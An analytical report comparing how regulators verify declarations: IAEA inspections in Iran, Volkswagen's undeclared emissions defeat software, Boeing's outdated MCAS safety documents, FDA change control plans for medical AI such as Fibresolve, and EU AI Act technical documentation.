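The IAEA asked Iran about the Isfahan plant again on 6 February 2026. Iran replied that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not say where it was or whether it had contained uranium. On 18 February the IAEA repeated an offer to examine the design somewhere else, such as the atomic energy organisation's headquarters in Tehran. Ten days later, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and inspections stopped altogether.

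Inspections resumed at one site, the Bushehr nuclear power station on the Gulf coast. Iran had recently updated the questionnaires for its three reactor units, two of which were still under construction. On 1–3 June 2026 the IAEA examined all three questionnaires and inspected the site with Iran's cooperation, according to its 4 June report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). This was an ordinary round of declaration and verification during a crisis, but it covered only 3 of Iran's 22 declared facilities and none of the enrichment plants.

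Inspectors visited Bushehr again in September but got no further, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month the Board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it still did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether there was nuclear material inside. Iran had not let the agency inspect the plant or see the design plans, according to The Times of Israel's *UN nuclear watchdog increasingly concerned about Iran enrichment plant, report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in a network of tunnels. It is number five on the IAEA's list of declared facilities, under the name of the city.

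Iran says war has made inspection impossible. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador, pointed out that the IAEA had itself stopped work and pulled out its staff for safety reasons. He relied on Articles 61 and 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which cover impossibility of performance and a fundamental change of circumstances. He said Iran had not suspended its obligations but could not perform them under such conditions.

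In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States answered that, according to the IAEA, no current technical or nuclear safety reason kept inspectors out of the damaged plants. Iran was unlikely to find this persuasive, because the United States had bombed those plants.

Iran's argument is reasonable for a site under bombardment, but much less so for documents. Iran could show inspectors the drawings in Tehran without anyone going near the plant, and it could give the location in a letter. It may instead be refusing because the location of an intact plant would be very useful to whoever was planning the next raid. Keeping the papers on Iranian premises would not keep the location secret, because the inspectors who read them would still know where the plant is.

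### What inspectors caught and what they missed

The IAEA did best at plants that Iran had declared and allowed it to enter. Iran's mission in Vienna noted that in 2024 Iran accounted for 144 of the 224 design information verifications and 493 of the 682 inspections in the 32 countries that have safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. Such frequent visits, some of them unannounced, are probably why the change at Fordow went unnoticed for only five days. If Iran had restored the declared connections before the second visit, the particles might have been the inspectors' only evidence.

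The IAEA was much worse at finding places that Iran had not declared. It has concluded that Iran milled uranium ore and converted it into other compounds at an undeclared pilot plant at Varamin between 1999 and 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004. Samples that inspectors took there in August 2020 contained man-made particles of uranium. Iran says that the site extracted sodium sulphate, and it suspects sabotage. If the IAEA is right, its methods detected traces of the work 17 years after it ended, but it missed the plant while it was operating. This failure was largely technical, since inspectors need a lead before they can know which building to sample.

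Inspectors visited Varamin using complementary access under the Additional Protocol. They lost that access in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the protocol, and they have not been inside Iran's centrifuge workshops since. The IAEA therefore cannot say how many centrifuges Iran has.

These losses were political, because Iran withdrew permission for methods that worked. The late declarations had different causes. In 2002 the problem was the original deadline, which still applied to Iran although the IAEA's Board had already replaced it with a better rule. After 2007 Iran declined to follow the better rule. At Isfahan, the inspectors know how to do the work, but they don't know the exact location and don't have permission to go there. The attacks explain why the June 2025 visit was cancelled, but not why Iran has shown the inspectors no drawings for 17 months.

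The most serious gap concerns material that the IAEA had already counted. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the bombing began, and it had verified all but 8 kilograms. A significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235, so the stock amounts to about ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to be able to detect the diversion of one within a month. Iran had stored some of the stock in tunnels at Isfahan. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance on commercial satellite images, but it could not tell from them what the vehicles were carrying.

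## Certified software that differed from its declaration at Volkswagen and Boeing

Car and aircraft regulators in the United States have far more power over manufacturers than the IAEA has over a government. They can demand documents, test the product and withhold the certificate the maker needs to sell it. Even so, they have certified software that did not match its maker's description. Volkswagen deliberately left a feature out of its description. Boeing described a flight-control function, then made it much more powerful and did not revise some of the documents explaining why it was safe.

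### What Volkswagen left off its list

Before selling a car in the United States, a manufacturer must get a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets the pollution limits. The application must list every *auxiliary emission control device*. The term covers any part of the design, including software, that adjusts or switches off the emission controls in response to something it senses, such as temperature, speed or gear. The manufacturer must say what each device senses and controls, and must justify any that makes the controls less effective.

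Some of these devices are legitimate. A manufacturer may, for example, need to weaken the emissions controls temporarily to protect the engine from damage. The law bans a *defeat device*, which weakens the controls in ordinary driving without such a justification. EPA engineers use the list to judge which devices are acceptable before the cars go on sale, but they can judge only the devices that the manufacturer has listed.

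Volkswagen's diesel cars had two sets of engine settings, one for the official test, in which the emission controls worked fully, and one for ordinary driving, in which they did much less. The software detected the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and switched settings accordingly. The EPA said in its September 2015 notice of violation that Volkswagen's certification applications had described neither the switch nor the settings for ordinary driving.

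### Why laboratory certification missed it

In the main US test, a driver takes the car through a fixed pattern of speeds on rollers in a laboratory for about 31 minutes. The wheels turn, but nobody steers. The fixed pattern makes results for different cars comparable, but it also means the manufacturer knows exactly what the car will go through.

US rules also required tests on cars that had covered at least 50,000 miles, but these tests also took place on rollers. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) pointed out in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* that US rules required on-road emissions checks for heavy vehicles but not for cars.

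More demanding laboratory tests might not have solved the problem. The team had two Volkswagens tested on a harsher cycle, with hard acceleration and speeds of up to 129 km/h. One emitted about 97% less nitrogen oxides than the limit for the standard test. The other exceeded that limit by about 58%, but still emitted far less than it did on the road.

### Three cars on the road in California

The road tests began as ordinary environmental research. European researchers had found that diesel cars on certain routes emitted, on average, four to seven times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, wanted to know how diesels performed under the stricter US limits, so it hired a team at West Virginia University. The project award was about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

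The team rented two cars and got another from a private owner. It checked them for fault codes, fitted them with a portable exhaust analyser, and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars were Volkswagens with the same 2.0-litre engine but different emission controls. One stored nitrogen oxides in a trap, and the other broke them down with a urea solution. The remaining car, from another manufacturer, had a larger engine and also used urea.

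Dividing the team's average results by the limit of 0.043 grams per kilometre gives these multiples:

| Route | Volkswagen with trap | Volkswagen with urea | Third car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Ontario to Los Angeles, 70 km | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City, Los Angeles, 26 km | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road, Ontario to Mount Baldy, 59 km | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City, San Diego, 21 km | 34 | 16 | Not tested |
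| City, San Francisco, 27 km | Not tested | 19 | 1.2 |

The same two Volkswagens had passed the standard test on rollers at California's certification laboratory, one with emissions at about half the limit and the other at a little over a third of it. The contrast is especially striking for the Los Angeles city route, because it closely follows the streets on which the standard test was based.

The third car's emissions stayed close to the limit on most routes, so real traffic alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results. But it emitted almost ten times the limit on the mountain road, so a high reading on one route does not prove cheating. The team also drove the urea-equipped Volkswagen nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged six times the limit, but met it on flat stretches with the cruise control on.

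Thompson and colleagues took the good laboratory results as confirmation that the cars were working as intended, and accused no one. They suggested technical explanations for the second Volkswagen's high emissions, such as an undersized catalyst or settings that limited urea use. They also cautioned against generalising from three cars, whose makes they did not name. The university identified the two high emitters as Volkswagens in WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

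### What the EPA found

When the EPA and the California Air Resources Board asked Volkswagen for an explanation, the company blamed technical problems and began a recall in December 2014. California tested the cars again and found that the recall had achieved little. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after the two agencies made clear that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until they understood the results.

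On 18 September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing the software in four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. Volkswagen told the agencies that three generations of its cars had settings intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that in normal driving the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

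Volkswagen left the software out of its applications for seven model years, and nobody discovered this by reading them. The West Virginia team found the high emissions without knowing that the software existed, by measuring exhaust in conditions unlike those of the certification test. But a road test could not show why emissions were high, so regulators had to threaten to refuse the next certificate to get an explanation.

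### How MCAS grew

The Boeing 737 MAX is an updated version of an airliner that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified in 1967. Boeing gave it larger engines and, because the 737 sits close to the ground, mounted them further forward and higher. This changed how the plane handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Pilots felt the resistance in the control column slacken, when it should have changed smoothly, in one manoeuvre that the FAA requires for certification.

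Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The plane had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

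At first MCAS could act only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then Boeing's test pilots found that the plane handled badly near a stall at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016, about a year before certification, senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS act at low speeds as well and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, about four times as far.

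Boeing had already used a system called MCAS on a military tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and acted only once per activation, and a pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version could act repeatedly. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused it to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times while the pilots tried to counter it. The crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty reading activated MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

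### The safety documents Boeing did not revise

After the second crash, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the plane's flight controls. The team's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that Boeing's system safety assessment covered Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, but the FAA certified the plane with Revision E. In Revision C, MCAS worked only at high speed. Revision D extended it to low speeds. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing also had not updated the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe the expansion.

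Boeing's engineers considered high speed the critical case, so they concluded that adding low speeds did not require revising the safety assessment. This reasoning had some basis, since a given movement of the stabiliser has more effect in faster air. But it left out how much further the stabiliser could now move before a pilot reacted.

MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds of a malfunction. In that time the stabiliser would move

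$$0.27 \times 4 \approx 1.1 \text{ degrees}$$

At that rate, the original limit would have stopped the movement after about two seconds, whatever the pilot did. Under the new limit, it could continue for about nine seconds. The design's safety therefore depended more than before on the pilots reacting quickly. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations were no worse than a single one, because the pilots would return the stabiliser to its proper position each time.

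Boeing had evidence that pilots might be slower. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing noted this in internal documents from 2015 on but did not tell the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to, according to the House committee. A revised safety assessment would at least have given reviewers a chance to ask how long pilots took to respond.

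### What the FAA's reviewers knew

FAA staff who took part in test flights knew that Boeing had changed MCAS. The agency's certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the Department of Transportation's inspector general that they had not known, Courthouse News reported.

About three hours after Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it.

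Many of the plane's certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, and the description of MCAS was scattered among them, which made it hard for anyone to see the whole system. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what could go wrong, too late to influence the design. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that FAA technical staff could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

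The FAA also lets some manufacturers' employees do certification work on its behalf. This practice is common worldwide and gives regulators access to expertise they could not easily hire. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had kept two safety analyses covering MCAS for its own approval, but handed one to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, two months before it certified the plane. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500.

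When a design raises unusual questions, the FAA and the manufacturer set out how to resolve them in an *issue paper*. They wrote 88 for the 737 MAX, none of them specifically about MCAS. The international reviewers believed that FAA technical staff would probably have required one if they had fully understood MCAS. The reviewers thought that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

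### Boeing's account

Boeing says it did not hide MCAS. In a letter to the House committee in September 2020, it said its employees had repeatedly told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS over many years, and had described it to them as new. It also said that it had told the FAA many times that MCAS had been expanded to work at low speeds, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded version on certification flights.

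The committee accepted that Boeing had told regulators about MCAS, including some of the changes. But the inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Both accounts can be true, because Boeing could have told some FAA employees about a change, or let them see it in flight, without putting it in the documents that other employees use to judge whether the plane is safe.

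Some Boeing employees had also tried to keep MCAS from attracting attention. At a 2013 meeting, they worried that presenting it as a new function could have a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also adjusts the stabiliser automatically. The committee conceded that this was technically accurate and said it was difficult to know whether Boeing's later omissions were deliberate. Boeing admitted in a January 2021 agreement with US prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that assessed pilot training. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

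Boeing's failure was therefore more than an oversight in document control, but it differed from Volkswagen's. The safety assessment described an earlier version of MCAS that Boeing had since replaced. Volkswagen's list was incomplete from the first application, and the company had designed the missing feature to deceive the emissions test.

According to HSToday, the inspector general later found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. If a company could follow the process and still have an outdated safety assessment on the day of certification, the process needed a step that would force an update.

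### What regulators changed afterwards

Regulators responded mainly by testing cars in less predictable ways. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers that it was adding tests designed to find defeat devices, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). The European Union (EU) was already preparing to include road tests in its approval of new models, as ICCT (2014) noted, and began requiring them in 2017. It had also considered laboratory tests with randomly generated speed patterns. In 2016, the EU also began requiring manufacturers to declare software strategies that alter emissions.

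These measures made Volkswagen's method of cheating much riskier but could not rule out others. ICCT (2020) still listed unidentified defeat devices among the things that more on-road measurements might reveal.

The FAA kept the 737 MAX out of US service from March 2019 until November 2020 while Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors and acts only once for each high angle of attack. The FAA's review of the fixes (FAA, 2021) treated reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands as separate safety issues. A board of independent safety, systems and flight-test experts also evaluated the redesign, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

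Congress made the more lasting change in December 2020, when it passed a law on what manufacturers must declare. The maker of a large airliner must give the FAA details of any system that can change the plane's flight path without a command from the pilots, including the ways the system can fail. It must also report any design change that would materially alter what it has already submitted. The FAA must check at several stages of certification whether a system has changed so much that it should count as novel. These rules are meant to catch changes like Boeing's redesign of March 2016.

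The remedies suit the failures reasonably well. Volkswagen already had a legal duty to list its software and ignored it, so asking for more detail would probably have produced more false information. In Boeing's case, observing the plane in flight was not enough, because MCAS became dangerous when a sensor failed. To test for that, an engineer first had to know that MCAS depended on a single sensor and how far it could move the stabiliser, which an accurate declaration would have stated.

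Tests of the finished product can also be unreliable if the manufacturer has too much influence over them. During the recertification of the 737 MAX, the FAA used a simulator to measure how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced those tests. The West Virginia team had avoided this problem by getting its Volkswagens from a rental agency and a private owner.

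## US approval in advance of changes to medical AI

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress made aircraft manufacturers report important design changes to the FAA. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, can approve changes in advance. When a manufacturer applies for authorisation, it can describe a future change and the tests the changed device will have to pass. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make the change later without applying again.

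The FDA developed this arrangement for software that learns from data. The FDA authorises a device on the evidence for one version. The manufacturer can then collect more scans or heart traces and train a better model, but the FDA has seen no evidence about that model. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* points out that an algorithm that keeps learning could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. Most manufacturers have avoided this problem by not letting the software learn after authorisation. According to *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after it goes on sale, more than 1,500 devices with machine learning had FDA authorisation by June 2026, and manufacturers generally lock the models when the devices are authorised. A locked model stays as declared, but it cannot improve, and it may become less accurate if hospitals buy different scanners or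 treat different patients.

### When a change needs a new application

Many devices reach the US market through a *510(k)* submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to a *predicate*, a device already legally on sale. The manufacturer later needs a new 510(k) for a major change in the intended use, or for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. High-risk devices need full premarket approval, and their threshold is lower, because almost any change that affects safety or effectiveness requires a supplement. The manufacturer is the first to judge whether a change crosses the threshold. If the change does not, the manufacturer notes it in its own records and makes the change without a new submission.

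Manufacturers retrain a model to make it more effective, so under this rule, the better the retraining works, the more likely they are to need a new application.

### What Congress allowed

The FDA proposed the *predetermined change control plan* (PCCP) in a 2019 discussion paper. In December 2022 Congress put it into law as section 515C of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that is consistent with an authorised plan needs no new submission, even if the older rule would have required one.

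For a plan submitted in a 510(k), the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices* requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it. The device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

The U.S. Code also requires a company that wants to use the device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, as it was before any changes under the plan. Otherwise the FDA could be measuring new devices against versions it had never reviewed.

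The FDA explained how to write a plan in its guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), and issued the current edition in August 2025. The new edition has the same three parts and also includes six worked scenarios, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that doesn't follow it has to satisfy the law another way.

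### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects afterwards. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description also covers how often updates will come, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will get the same one. Hospitals can have different models if the plan explains which local conditions justify this. The FDA will also consider plans for devices that update themselves, and it suggests that manufacturers limit how far such updates can go.

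The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect data and keep test data separate from the training process, what it will retrain, which results will count as a pass, and how it will release and monitor the update. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If a change fails because of a problem with the change itself, the protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording the failure and not releasing the change.

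The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

The benefits office's declaration listed permitted changes but included no tests for them, so it amounted to a description of modifications without a protocol.

### Which changes a plan can cover

A plan can cover retraining that improves performance on the same type of input. It can also allow new sources of input, such as another make of scanner, and a few new inputs, such as the patient's age. It can cover adapting the device to a subgroup of the patients it already serves. It cannot cover changes to the intended use. The FDA also thinks it could not assess in advance most changes to the *indications for use*, meaning the conditions and patients the device is for.

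The guidance illustrates these limits with hypothetical devices:

| Device | Change under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity kept within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Running on more smartphones whose cameras meet a declared minimum | Using a heat-sensing camera, or offering the software to patients |
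| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, checked against a different reference standard from the declared one |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining for higher sensitivity; supporting more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs as well |

In the monitor example, the manufacturer follows its protocol and then notices that the retrained model can also predict instability. The manufacturer didn't plan this ability, but it still needs a new submission before it can claim it. In the ventilator example, the change itself is on the list, but it falls outside the plan solely because the method of checking it differs.

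A manufacturer that wants to make a change outside the plan can ask the FDA to authorise the modified device, a modified plan or both. If it departs from the plan without asking, the FDA would generally treat the device as adulterated and misbranded. Selling such a device is illegal, and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction.

### A plan for lung-scan software

Fibresolve, from the Californian company Imvaria, analyses CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that doctors find hard to distinguish from more than 200 other lung diseases. Doctors use the result as one piece of evidence before deciding on invasive tests. The FDA authorised the software in 2024 after a 562-day review, according to the consultancy Innolitics. Imvaria applied again in June 2025 to add a change plan, and the FDA cleared it on 7 November.

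Under the clearance letter and public summary (FDA, 2025), Imvaria may modify the model's architecture, train on new data, and add inputs other than images, such as age, sex and lung-function results. For each change, Imvaria promises to compare the new version with the prior one, using the statistical standards from the original authorisation. Performance must be at least "non-inferior", but the summary gives no number for how much worse a version could be and still qualify. The term "model architecture modification" could describe almost any new neural network that reads the same scans.

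The numbers appeared in July 2026 in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a report on version 2 of the software by a team that included Imvaria staff. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity along with the scan, and combines its output with the original network's. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1 alone.

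The team used two measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software correctly leaves unflagged. Version 2 had to exceed 30% sensitivity and 80% specificity. The data also had to rule out a fall of 10 percentage points or more in either measure, compared with version 1. The team ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

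| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Both intervals lie well above −10, so version 2 passed. In net terms, it correctly flagged three more patients with the disease and wrongly flagged three fewer without it, but these differences could easily be chance, so they do not establish that it is better.

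The margin is generous for software that finds only 41% of cases. In a large enough trial, a version that found 32% would pass, although it would miss more than a fifth of the patients whom version 1 catches. Small losses could also add up. If $s_0$ is the original sensitivity and each version may fall short of the previous one by up to $\delta$, then after $k$ updates the plan guarantees only

$$s_k \geq s_0 - k\delta$$

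If sensitivity starts at 41% and each update can lower it by 10 points, two updates could bring it down to 21%. The FDA's guidance recommends also comparing updates with the original version, which would catch such a decline. Fibresolve's public summary mentions only a comparison with the prior version, but the 30% minimum would prevent sensitivity from falling that far.

That minimum is hard to find in the FDA's own documents. The 2025 summary refers to the standards for the original device. According to Innolitics, the original standard required the software to be at least as sensitive as a panel of experts, who found 20% of cases. An outsider could not have worked out the 30% minimum from this.

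Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues tested version 2 on the same patients Imvaria had used to test version 1, and they acknowledge that this was not a new independent validation. Reusing these patients allows a clean comparison between versions, but their records date from 2005 to 2018, so the results are weak evidence of how the software performs on today's patients and scanners. A company could also get a flattering result, partly through luck, by trying many candidate models on the same patients and releasing the best one. On the thinner-slice scans for which Imvaria intends the software, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, but the confidence interval went down to 76%, so the test could not rule out a specificity below the 80% minimum.

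### How common plans are and what they reveal

The FDA authorised 168 devices with machine learning in 2024, and 28 of them (16.7%) had a predetermined change control plan, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The share may have grown since, because the first final guidance on these plans came out only in December 2024.

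Anyone can check whether a device has a plan in the FDA's public database, which has a field for it, as the Fibresolve entry shows. It is harder to learn what the plan allows, because manufacturers can leave trade secrets out of their public summaries. The FDA recommends that these summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance a change must reach and how users will be told about it. Fibresolve's summary clearly describes the kinds of change but is vague about the required performance.

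Summaries also often lack basic facts about the original tests. Only 77 of the 168 gave any information about patients' sex, race or ethnicity, and only 26 covered race or ethnicity. If the first summary does not show how well a device performs for different groups, outsiders cannot tell whether retraining has widened any gap in performance between those groups.

Even less is known about how devices perform after an update. *AEGIS* notes that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture gradual declines in performance, because they are not reportable events. In autumn 2025 the FDA asked the industry for practical ways to measure performance in real use. It said that tests on past data and fixed benchmarks were not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions (Law, 2025, *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*). The published test of Fibresolve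 version 2 used past data.

### Whether the manufacturer should check its own changes

Once a plan is in force, the manufacturer runs the tests, decides whether the change has passed and keeps the results. The FDA can see them if it inspects the company. It also expects a summary of the changes with the manufacturer's next application, but does not intend to review again whether the changes were adequate. The FAA took a similar risk of relying on a company to judge its own product when it delegated certification work to Boeing. But the FDA agrees to the tests and pass marks before anyone knows the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away.

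The strength of this safeguard depends on the plan's wording. If a plan allows any new architecture that is "non-inferior", the manufacturer has a lot of freedom, unless the confidential version is much more specific. The EU's AI Act makes a similar exception for changes specified in advance, and it also leaves unclear how much detail is required, according to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*.

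Supporters of the plans mostly point to the drawbacks of working without them. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a society of surgeons, argues that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from patients. Imvaria's team says that comparing versions on a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than commissioning a clinical study for every revision. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not permit new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, countering the criticism that plans give manufacturers too much freedom.

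The supporters are probably right that plans are better than the usual practice of locking a model, since a plan at least requires the manufacturer to test each new version. But speed doesn't justify keeping the pass marks private. Imvaria published its margin and results in a journal without obvious harm, and the FDA could ask every manufacturer to include the same figures in the public summary.

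A newer worry is that developers may automate the testing. Some use a language model as a "judge" to score a medical system's answers, then keep the changes that score best. According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), the FDA's guidance calls for justified reference standards and separate test data but sets no threshold for how reliable such a judge must be. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change a judge selects under a plan. It acknowledges that nobody has yet tested how feasible or useful this is, and that some of its evidence on unreliable judges comes from preprints.

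### Devices built on general-purpose models

Fibresolve takes one kind of scan and gives a yes-or-no answer, so two percentages describe most of its performance. A device built on a generative model may accept any question, do several jobs and give different answers to the same input. MedTech Dive explains that this makes it harder to know the limits of the device's intended use or to notice when its performance declines. A plan for such a device would have to define the permitted configurations and what counts as a pass for each.

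On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI-enabled medical devices, with 26 questions and comments due by 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change in policy, but the paper does indicate how the agency is thinking. A device's risk would depend on how strongly it directs users towards an action or whether it takes the action itself, and on the consequences of a wrong output, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026). The FDA would evaluate the finished device as configured, not just the general-purpose model inside it, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

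Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper considers several ways to handle changes, ranging from a note in the manufacturer's records to a new FDA authorisation, with change plans as one option. The paper also raises the possibility of rerunning the original benchmarks after a modification.

Changes are hardest to approve in advance when the device manufacturer does not make them. Imvaria trains its own model, so it can say in advance what it will change. A company that builds a device on another firm's model may not control when that model changes, and may get no warning.

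The FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary *master file*, in which a model's developer would confidentially give the agency details of the architecture, the sources of the training data and its commitments about updates, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Device manufacturers could rely on this information even though the developer would not share it with them. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each manufacturer would still have to show that its product was safe and effective. The file would be most useful if the developer committed to keeping a snapshot of the model available for long enough to test its replacement. A developer with many other customers may not want to promise this for a few medical devices.

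## Technical documentation, updates and inspection under the EU AI Act

The FDA reads a change plan before authorising a medical device. The EU's AI Act requires a much fuller account of the design and covers many more kinds of AI, but in most cases no authority sees the account before release. The developer keeps it on file and hands it over if an official asks.

The Act became law in August 2024 and applies in stages. Under the Act, a *provider* is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and a *deployer* is an organisation that uses a system in its work. The Act sets separate documentation duties for *high-risk* systems and for *general-purpose* models, such as the language models behind chatbots. A voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail on the duties for general-purpose models.

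### The file on a high-risk system

The Act lists uses that can make an AI system high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring people for credit and deciding who gets public benefits. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that already needs outside certification.

The provider must write the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. In the European Commission's text of Annex IV, the file starts with the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones. The provider also explains the system's general logic, what it is designed to optimise and the assumptions behind the main design choices. If the system builds on somebody else's pre-trained model, the file must explain how the provider used, integrated or modified it. The provider also describes where the training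 data came from and how it was labelled and cleaned. The person responsible must date and sign the test reports.

Annex IV requires an entry on changes planned in advance, test reports for those changes, and a record of the relevant changes the provider has made over the system's life.

The documentation required by Annex IV is close in scope to a nuclear design questionnaire, but it identifies the system only by its version. Annex IV does not require a *hash*, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector who reads "version 4.2" in the documentation therefore needs another way to confirm that the version 4.2 running on the server is the one documented.

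Smaller companies can give the same information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design.

### Who checks it

Before release, the provider must carry out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring, credit and benefits, the provider does this alone. It examines its own file, confirms that its development process is consistent with the file, and signs a declaration of conformity.

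Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, can require a check by a *notified body*, a certification organisation that a national government has designated. Their providers must use one unless they have fully applied official technical standards, in which case they can choose to check the systems themselves.

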